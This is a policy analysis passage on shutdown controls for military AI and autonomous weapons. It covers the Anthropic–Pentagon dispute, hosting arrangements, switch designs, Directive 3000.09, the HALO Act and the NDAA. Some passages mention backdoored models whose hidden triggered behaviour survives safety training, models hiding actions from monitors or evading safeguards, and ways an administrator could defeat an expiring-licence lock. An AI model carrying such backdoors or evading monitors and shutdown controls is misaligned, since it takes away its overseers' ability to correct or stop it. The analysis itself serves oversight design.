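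On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

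Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Michael evidently still hoped for a deal, since he emailed Amodei the next day that the two sides were "very close here".

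The Pentagon relied on two laws, which have to be challenged in different courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Challenges under a 2011 law on the military's own supply chain go to an ordinary federal court. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers government purchasing more widely, go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March. The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million contract, and OpenAI made a deal to supply the military instead, according to Newsday.

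### Two courts and two outcomes

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. Defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

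Anthropic filed its main brief in the appeal on 22 April, and the judges heard argument on 19 May. In her final decision in the California case in August, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied the 2011 law. According to Gellis and Masnick in *supply chain risk*, she cancelled the designation under that law and made her ban on the measures permanent.

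The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the 2011 law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

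The second designation therefore still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

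### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In a four-page memo written on 2 March, Michael set out the government's fears. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also thought the model might contain backdoors, or might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

Michael's main example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But he identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

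In its April brief, Anthropic said it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. A declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, supplied the technical detail:

- Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It cannot access, alter or shut down the model after that.
- It cannot see the prompts that military users enter. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring tool cannot block anything.
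- A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, somebody must replace it with a newly trained model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it.

Anthropic was almost certainly right about the model already installed. The declaration is a company's own account in a lawsuit it wanted to win, but the government offered no evidence against it, despite having a strong motive to contradict it and being able to inspect the systems concerned. The government had also started an audit for malicious changes to the Anthropic software it already used, and did not claim to have found any. By August, it had backed away from the idea of a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

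The government has a stronger argument about future models. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote switch, and the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is a fair point, because a military will want newer models, and the developer decides what each one is trained to refuse.

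That influence works slowly, though, and the Pentagon chooses when to install a new version. Its tests would probably reveal a model that refused to plan strikes, but would be much less likely to reveal one that misbehaved only on a rare cue. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that such hidden behaviour can survive later safety training. The danger is real, but any vendor could pose it, as Judge Lin observed, and a remote kill switch would not affect it.

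Anthropic could also have stopped supplying new versions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter access creates an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. Michael said in the podcast that the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on one vendor at the time, so the worry was reasonable. But the old model would have kept working without an upgrade, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

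Government agencies could also cut off access to Claude themselves. On the day of Trump's order, the federal personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude. The agency that runs USAi, a shared AI service for the government, announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models there. Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed the models within about a week. The Pentagon gave its own units up to 180 days. Its administrators could presumably have blocked Claude just as fast, but other systems had come to depend on it, and finding out which systems will stop working may be the slowest part of a shutdown for a military customer.

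### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published a summary of its own Pentagon agreement on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, that it would keep control of its safety software, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. It said these arrangements would let it check for itself that the military respected its limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

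| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms and Pentagon systems | In the cloud only |
| Who operates the safeguards | Nobody at Anthropic, after delivery | OpenAI |
| What the developer can see | No prompts or risk scores | Enough, by OpenAI's account, to check its limits |
| How the limits work | By contract | By contract and through software |

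On these terms, OpenAI has more power over a running military model than Anthropic had, because software that checks each prompt could presumably refuse them all. Yet the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, partly for its supposed power to interfere. The obvious explanation is that officials cared more about whether a company might object to a mission than whether it could technically stop one.

OpenAI's summary did not say whether the company could suspend the service during an operation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems reluctant to try. *anthropic*, a collection of posts by Beadon, Moody and colleagues on the blog Techdirt, quotes a partial transcript of a March staff meeting. In it, Altman told employees that they might approve of one military operation and dislike another, but they "don't get to weigh in on that". In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the agreement's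 safety layer "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge whether he is right without knowing how the software behaves when OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree.

### Who can stop a model under three hosting arrangements

Who can shut down a model depends on who runs the servers. A developer can offer the model through its own service, which customers reach over a network. It can also put a copy in a government cloud, where a cloud company runs machines reserved for government work. Some of these clouds have no link to the public internet, but company staff with security clearances still maintain the machines. Or the developer can give a copy to the armed forces, which run it themselves on an isolated network, such as one aboard a ship.

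| Action | Developer's own service | Government cloud | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The developer | The cloud company or the military's administrators; the developer only if it operates part of the system | The military's operators |
| Cut a user's access | The developer or the customer's administrators | The military's administrators or the cloud company | The military's administrators |
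| Confirm a shutdown | The developer, from its own records | The cloud company; the developer must usually take its word | The military; an outsider would need clearance and access to the machines |
| Recall the weights | Nobody needs to, since they never left | The cloud company can delete its copies if the contract allows | Only the military can delete them, and backups may survive |

A model is easiest to stop, and least dependable for an army, when it runs on the developer's own service. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can intervene while somebody is using the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two commercial models for everyone, so an army that relied on either would have lost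 it.

In a government cloud, the cloud company may matter more than the developer, because it can stop the machines and see that they have stopped. Microsoft used this power in 2025 when it disabled services for Israel's defence ministry. If the worry is that a company might cut off the armed forces in wartime, the cloud company deserves at least as much attention as Anthropic, the focus of Michael's memo.

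An isolated network gives the military full control of the model and full responsibility for it. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault in the model, it can only report it. Deletion of the weights is also hard to prove, because an officer can show an inspector an empty disk but can't show that no other copy exists.

### Where the two bills would fail

SB 1047's shutdown duty depended on whether the developer "controlled" a copy of the model. That test works for the developer's own service. In a government cloud, the answer would depend on the contract. OpenAI might well control a model whose safeguards it operates, while Anthropic would have a strong argument that it did not control Claude Gov. On an isolated network, the developer would not control the copy, so the duty would not require it to do anything.

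The limit was sensible, but it meant that a military unit running its own copy of the model would not have had to keep a way to stop it. The bill's separate duty on large computing clusters might have applied to a cloud company, but not to a server rack on a ship.

The AI Kill Switch Act fails in a different way, because it could require a company to have its shutdown capabilities even for copies of a model that the company does not control. Anthropic had none of these capabilities for Claude Gov as the court record describes it. It saw no prompts, so it could not even recognise a dangerous pattern of use. The Act also would not require the company to report an incident that it never learned about.

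A cloud company could fill part of this gap. If it sells access to a frontier model and earns enough from it, the Act may cover the company directly, and Homeland Security could order it to stop the machines, but no company is in that position on an isolated network.

Homeland Security could in theory require developers to build a remote off switch into every copy of a model. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, another part of the government might then exclude military suppliers for having that switch. If the risk that a company might stop its product from working can justify excluding the company, whatever its motive, a remote off switch looks like good evidence of that risk. The technology trade association CCIA already complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.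 Congress would need to specify that a switch required by law does not count as such a risk.

### A switch held by the military

The simplest remedy is to give the shutdown duty to whoever runs the model. The armed forces would have to keep a tested means of stopping inference on their own network, name the officers who may use it, and record each use. The mechanism could be a military version of OpenAI's Control Room.

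The officers on site know what the model is doing and what will happen if it stops. They can move to a backup before they shut it down, and they don't have to phone anyone. The shutdown switch also needs no outside connection, so it gives an enemy no new route into the network. It is also consistent with the principle, which Amodei publicly accepted, that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

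The objection is that the organisation that wants the mission to succeed would also decide whether the model is too dangerous to use. A commander mid-campaign has strong reasons to tolerate a fault. Nobody outside would know about the fault, and Homeland Security could not check that the commander had obeyed an order to stop. The developer may also understand the fault better than anyone on the base. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, but the military would not gain that knowledge by having a shutdown switch.

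It would help to require the developer to warn the military about any serious fault it finds in a model of the same type as the one on the classified network. A named officer would then have to either stop the model or record the reasons for not doing so, within a fixed time. This is practical even on an isolated network, because it's usually easier to bring information into such a network than to get it out. An inspector with the right clearance could read the officers' reasons later.

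### A jointly held switch

A joint switch would let the developer share in the decision, usually through cleared staff who work inside the network. The design depends on whether either party can stop the model alone or both must agree.

If either the developer or the Pentagon can shut down the model alone, one can still act when the other misses or ignores a fault. But this gives the developer the veto that Hegseth objected to, along with the technical means to enforce it. It also gives an enemy two groups of people to bribe, impersonate or hack. If both must agree, a rogue employee cannot disable the model in a battle, but a worried officer cannot stop it without the developer's approval. Getting that approval would take too long in Michael's two-minute missile scenario, so an emergency stop should not require both parties to agree.

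Requiring the developer's consent makes more sense for restarting a model than for stopping it. The military could stop the model immediately without that consent. After certain faults, such as the model hiding its actions from its monitors, the military could restart it only once the developer's staff had confirmed the repair. Any delay would then affect the restart, when there is usually more time. The developer would still have a kind of veto, since it could delay its confirmation, so the defence secretary would need the power to override it in writing. Congress could ask to see those overrides.

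OpenAI's agreement is the natural place to try a joint restart rule because it already includes some of what the rule would need, namely cleared staff and safeguards that the company operates. Such a rule would be far harder to arrange aboard a submarine.

### An expiring licence

An expiring licence stops the model unless somebody renews it. The developer encrypts the weights and supplies software that decrypts them only with a valid certificate. Each certificate might last 90 days. Before it expires, an officer brings a new one into the network on a disk, so the system never needs an outside connection.

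Of the three remedies, only expiring licences address copies that nobody can reach. If an enemy captures a command post, the model there should stop working by the end of the licence period. A forgotten copy on an old server would also stop working. Renewal would also force somebody to check every few months whether the model is still safe enough to use, which might otherwise not happen until after an accident.

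An expiring licence is too slow for an emergency. If developers discover a serious fault on a random day of a 90-day licence, the model can keep running for another 45 days on average. Shorter licences reduce the wait but increase the chance that a renewal certificate arrives late, and a model that switches itself off during an attack could get people killed. The software could give warnings, allow a grace period, or fall back to a simpler mode instead of stopping immediately, but each of these options also gives a thief more time to use a stolen model.

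A skilled administrator who controls the machines might defeat the lock by setting back the clock or copying the weights while the software has them unlocked. A lock built into the chips would be stronger, but Barnett and colleagues judged that technology far from ready. An expiring licence will probably stop a careless user and slow down a thief, but a determined government that already has the hardware would soon get around it.

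The biggest political difficulty is deciding who issues the certificates. If the developer does, it can disable a military system by letting them expire, which is very close to what Michael feared. A government body outside the chain of command, such as a testing office, could issue them instead and take the developer's fault reports into account. The developer would lose its leverage, and the unit using the model would no longer be the only judge of whether to keep using it. For an isolated network, this arrangement plus an emergency switch held by the military looks better than any switch held by the developer.

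## What US military rules already require for deactivating weapons

The US military already requires of its weapons some of what civilian stop provisions require of AI products. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012 and a principle on deactivating AI since 2020. Both are internal policies that the department's leaders can rewrite, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. Several members of Congress want to put the existing rules into law, and some want to make them stricter.

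### The governable principle

In February 2020, the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governable principle is the closest thing the Pentagon has to a general stop provision. It commits the department to design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It also calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require.

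The principle applies to all the department's AI, including decision-support systems and general-purpose models as well as weapons. It doesn't specify who should be able to deactivate a system, how quickly, or what state the system should end up in. It also provides for deactivation only in response to unintended behaviour, which doesn't include a targeting program working exactly as designed but using an out-of-date map.

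NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a matching principle, called governability, which also names disengagement and deactivation as responses to unintended behaviour.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

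The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably does not cover decision-support software on a headquarters computer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Pentagon would need a new definition to do that.

The directive's nearest equivalent to a stop button is its requirement that a weapon's interface give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions" and show them the system's status. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, this rule sets no time limit, but it lacks Article 14's reference to a safe state.

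Another rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, without anyone having to press a button first. For example, a munition that has 30 minutes to find a radar inside a ten-kilometre square may not move on to search another area on its own when the time runs out.

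Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement, and that the Pentagon can no longer field a weapon unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that the new version weakens the testing requirement. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met these standards, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The directive lets commanders decide how large the limits are, so a weapon with a week to search an entire province could satisfy the wording.

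The rules less clearly require that an operator be able to call off an attack already under way. In AGORA's copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the glossary describes an "operator-supervised" weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a better test of how quickly operators must be able to stop a weapon than a fixed number of seconds, because it depends on the harm they have to prevent. But it is only a definition, and the Pentagon can still approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall after launch, which belongs to a different category.

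Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operators. The 2023 version has no such rule. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure and tells designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but says this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon that keeps attacking after losing its radio link can therefore comply, as long as it stays within its limits and officials accept the risk.

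### Senior review and its exceptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the forces can use them. In the first review, the officials check that the weapon is designed to end an engagement, or prompt an operator for input, when it can't stay within its limits. In the second, they check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating it and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

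Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

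The exception for fast attacks exists because a crew facing dozens of missiles can't approve each shot. It still covers only weapons that an operator can interrupt. Whether the operator has time to do so depends on how fast the attack is approaching and how far away it is.

The 2023 revision made these weapons harder to stop in one respect. Under the old exceptions, Scharre explains, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version lets the Pentagon defend a base with a weapon that has nobody near it. It also lets the Pentagon put a system like Aegis, which defends Navy ships, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. An operator can still send a stop command, but if it doesn't arrive, nobody is there to shut the weapon down by hand.

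The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the rules on deactivation and limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to use waivers sparingly and make its reviews transparent. The department has since been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch also noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

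### The order to rewrite the directive

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

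The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is vaguer than the governable principle, since corrective action could mean deactivating the system or patching its software later. The memorandum also calls for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed update could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

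Another clause of the memorandum, almost the reverse of a stop provision, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This rules out the kind of secret vendor switch that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. Developers would also find it hard to carry out a shutdown duty like SB 1047's for a military customer, unless the government agreed to let them keep a switch. A Homeland Security order under the Kill Switch Act would presumably count as federal approval.

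A company that repeatedly violates the memorandum's policies can lose its contracts, although agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

### What the HALO Act would add

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on autonomous weapons three days after the memorandum. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act (S. 4697), copies much of the directive, often word for word. If enacted, it would bind the defence secretary to the copied rules until Congress changed them. The bill also cites the 2020 ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the governable principle would continue to apply to weapons in that form even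 if the Pentagon rewrote it.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Procedures to activate and deactivate system functions | Procedures to activate, terminate and disable all weapon system functions | Mostly turns policy into law |
| A weapon that can't stay within its limits | Ends the engagement or asks an operator | Ends the engagement until an operator and a commander have evaluated it | Stricter |
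| Lost communications | No specific rule | The weapon may not attack targets that no authorised operator has selected | New |
| Senior review | Two approvals, with four exceptions | The same, but some defensive weapons in populated areas lose their exception | Mostly turns policy into law |
| Responsibility | Commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | One commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | New |

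The bill's requirement that operators be able to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions" goes a little further than the directive. The bill doesn't define "terminate" or "disable", but presumably "terminate" means ending the current activity and "disable" means keeping the weapon from starting again. The most important addition may be the word "all", because a manufacturer could comply with the directive by providing a way to switch off only some functions.

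If "all" is taken literally, a flying weapon such as a drone would lose its steering along with every other function and fall wherever it was, perhaps with a live warhead. A sensible procedure would disarm the warhead first, then steer the drone somewhere empty before shutting down the rest. The bill doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't require it either, because it never mentions a safe state.

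The bill is better on helping operators know when to stop a system. The system must report its status in real time or near real time, including the quality of the data it relies on. It must also keep records of its target data, its decision logic and what the operators did, which would help investigators after an accident. One of the most useful tests in the bill would examine whether operators have enough time to reject a machine's suggestion, but it is optional.

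The HALO Act's rule on ending engagements is much stricter than the directive's. Suppose the Army sends a drone to destroy three radar trucks in a valley within 20 minutes, and one drives out. Under the directive, the drone can request its operator's permission to follow. Under the HALO Act, it would have to break off the engagement until an operator and a commander had assessed what went wrong and recommended changes, by which time the truck would have escaped.

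This requirement is a poor fit here because a truck changing direction is not a malfunction, though similar rules that make a system easy to stop and hard to restart are often sensible. The bill also gives some of these decisions to the "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Under a literal reading, that could be a general thousands of miles away. Congress could solve both problems by letting a nearby officer approve small changes and requiring the full evaluation only for faults.

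The lost-communications rule may be the bill's most important addition. It revives the 2012 rule and extends it to fully autonomous weapons. If an armed uncrewed vehicle loses contact, it may not select and engage individual targets, groups or general classes of targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It could still attack a ship that its operator had already selected. The rule doesn't specify whether the vehicle should fly home, land or disarm itself.

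The wording doesn't settle how specific the operator's selection must be. If an operator tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the operator has arguably selected a class of targets, and the drone could keep searching after the link drops. But the operator hasn't selected any individual tank, so a stricter reading would make the drone stop searching. That reading would have a large effect because many militaries want autonomous weapons for their ability to keep fighting when an enemy jams communications. The wording also leaves unclear whether a weapon that never had a radio link could "lose" communications.

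The bill keeps the directive's exceptions to senior review but narrows the exception for defending against fast attacks. If a defensive weapon's engagement zone includes a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure, officials must first certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. This condition makes sense for a weapon that shoots down drones over a city, but oddly it doesn't apply to weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. A weapon guarding an uncrewed patrol boat in a crowded harbour would still be exempt from the review.

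Software that recommends targets is covered if it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A general-purpose model that an intelligence officer uses to summarise reports would be subject to the bill's separate list of prohibited uses, but not its deactivation rules. The prohibited uses include removing humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. The bill regulates only the Defense Department, so neither it nor the directive covers the CIA's drones.

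### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The HALO Act's ideas have a better chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft for fiscal 2027. These rules largely follow a different bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

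The committee's text would require systems to allow operator supervision, provide methods for "intervention or termination", and include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. If these rules apply to every autonomous weapon, they fill the directive's biggest gap, since a weapon that nobody can recall would no longer comply. Manual control is a limited fail-safe because it helps a crew aboard a ship but not the remote operator of a drone whose radio link has failed.

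The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would prohibit using AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts, even though the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

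An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would write Directive 3000.09 into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), the amendment would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon could still publish a new version, but that version could not require less than the law does. The committee approved the defense bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency, which he said Trump had shown by defying Congress in going to war with Iran.

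The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom. According to the Arms Control Association, it tells the department to update its own directive while taking many of the same issues into account. This would let the defence secretary decide how much of the current deactivation policy to keep. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and the question was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final act. The HALO Act, like the Kill Switch Act, will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first.

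An October bill from the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, covers commercial AI models rather than weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would require AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more to report worrying model behaviour. A company would have seven days to report a problem after finding it material, and 72 hours to report a security incident such as stolen weights. It would also have to disclose cases in which its models had evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. Officers who run a model on a classified network would learn from these disclosures when they might need an off switch, but the bill wouldn't provide one. Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for such networks.

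### Speed and operational freedom

The main objection to stricter rules is that they would slow the armed forces down, and an army that waits for a commander's evaluation may lose to one that doesn't. Vincent reports that defence officials want AI to speed up decisions against an opposing military.

This objection is weak against deactivation controls, which take no time until somebody uses them. The directive has required them for years, and it already relaxes its review for weapons that must react fastest. The objection is much stronger against the HALO Act's rules on ending engagements and on lost communications. An enemy could weaken a drone attack with a cheap jammer if every drone that lost contact had to stop looking for targets.

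Supporters can reply that a weapon its operators can't contact is also the one most likely to do unintended damage, because they can't signal it when refugees or their own infantry enter the area. A workable compromise would let a weapon continue for a short time within a small area if its commander had approved a class of targets there in advance. After that, it would have to return or disarm itself. The directive's limits on time and area already provide most of what this compromise would need.

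Speed can cause mistakes as well as win battles. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a missile strike on a school in Iran that killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led the Pentagon's Maven targeting system to a building that had once been part of a military compound, and that people "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If Baker is right, a stop button would probably not have prevented the strike, because the software had not malfunctioned and nobody knew there was a reason to press it. The HALO Act's requirement to report data quality might have helped if the system had flagged the record as ten years old.

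The other objection is that commanders need freedom to adapt, and a law is harder to change than a directive. The technology does move quickly, and Congress would probably write some details badly, as the HALO Act's definition of a commander suggests. But general duties to let operators intervene and to keep weapons within set limits are unlikely to go out of date. Congress could leave the technical details to the Pentagon and allow exceptions in emergencies. The HALO Act's section on senior review omits the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and adding it would answer part of the objection.

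The law would also protect the people who use these weapons. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the public and US allies were concerned about the United States' legal exposure if an autonomous system killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker.

### The Geneva talks

US rules don't bind other countries' militaries, and an international agreement isn't close. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN arms talks in Geneva for more than a decade. A group of government experts there has worked on elements of a possible agreement, but governments have disagreed about whether it should be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments.

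The experts agreed in their 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Directive 3000.09 already sets similar limits, so Washington could accept them without changing much. A duty to let operators intervene in an attack or deactivate a weapon would require more of every government. The negotiators could borrow the directive's description of a supervised weapon, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. They would then have to decide whether a weapon that can't meet that standard should be legal.

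## A stop button applied to three military systems

If the EU dropped the AI Act's military exclusion and applied Article 14(4)(e) to weapons in full, every weapon's operator would need a "stop" button, or something similar, that brings the weapon to a halt in a safe state. How hard this would be depends on how fast the weapon acts, whether a signal can reach it, and what happens once it stops. These factors differ greatly among a munition diving on a target, a gun defending a ship, and software that proposes targets. The distances and reaction times in these examples are illustrative, though some can be checked against published data on real systems.

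### A loitering munition in its final dive

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. Suppose one begins its final dive 1.5 km from an enemy truck at 150 metres per second, so it will hit in 10 seconds. Just as the dive begins, a bus pulls up beside the truck. The operator takes five seconds to notice the bus and decide to stop the attack, and the radio link takes another second to carry the stop command, which leaves four seconds before impact.

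The speed is realistic for a fast munition. Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025), a brochure for an Israeli munition, lists a top diving speed of 300 knots. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists 200 knots for another Israeli munition, and AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* lists a sprint speed of 115 mph for an American one.

| Munition | Speed | Time to cover 1.5 km | Left after 6 seconds for operator and link |
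|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 150 m/s | 10 s | 4 s |
| SkyStriker | 154 m/s | 9.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Mini Harpy | 103 m/s | 14.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Switchblade 600 | 51 m/s | 29.2 s | 23.2 s |

The last two rows may be too generous, because only SkyStriker's figure is specifically for a dive.

SkyStriker's operator can cancel a strike up to two seconds before impact, according to Army Technology. With the same cut-off, the illustrative munition's operator can save the bus only if it appears in the first two seconds of the dive. A slower or longer dive would give the operator more time, but it would also give the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

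The first safe state is to pull out of the dive and go back to circling, a capability all three manufacturers advertise. This is only temporary, since the Mini Harpy, for example, can stay up for about an hour. SkyStriker can return home if it has no authorised target. A munition that can't get home should disarm its warhead and come down in an empty place that its operator chose before launch, although somebody could still find the explosive later.

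The operator watching the video is the obvious person to press the button. A soldier near the truck might see the bus first, but radioing a warning could easily use up the two seconds. Giving that soldier a button as well would help, but the enemy could capture it.

Testers could fit the munition with an inert warhead, fly it at a target, move a dummy bus into view at random moments, and record whether the munition breaks off in time. They should repeat the test with the link jammed. If the stop mechanism works in all 300 of 300 trials, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. That many flights would be expensive with munitions that can't land, so much of the testing would have to be done in simulators.

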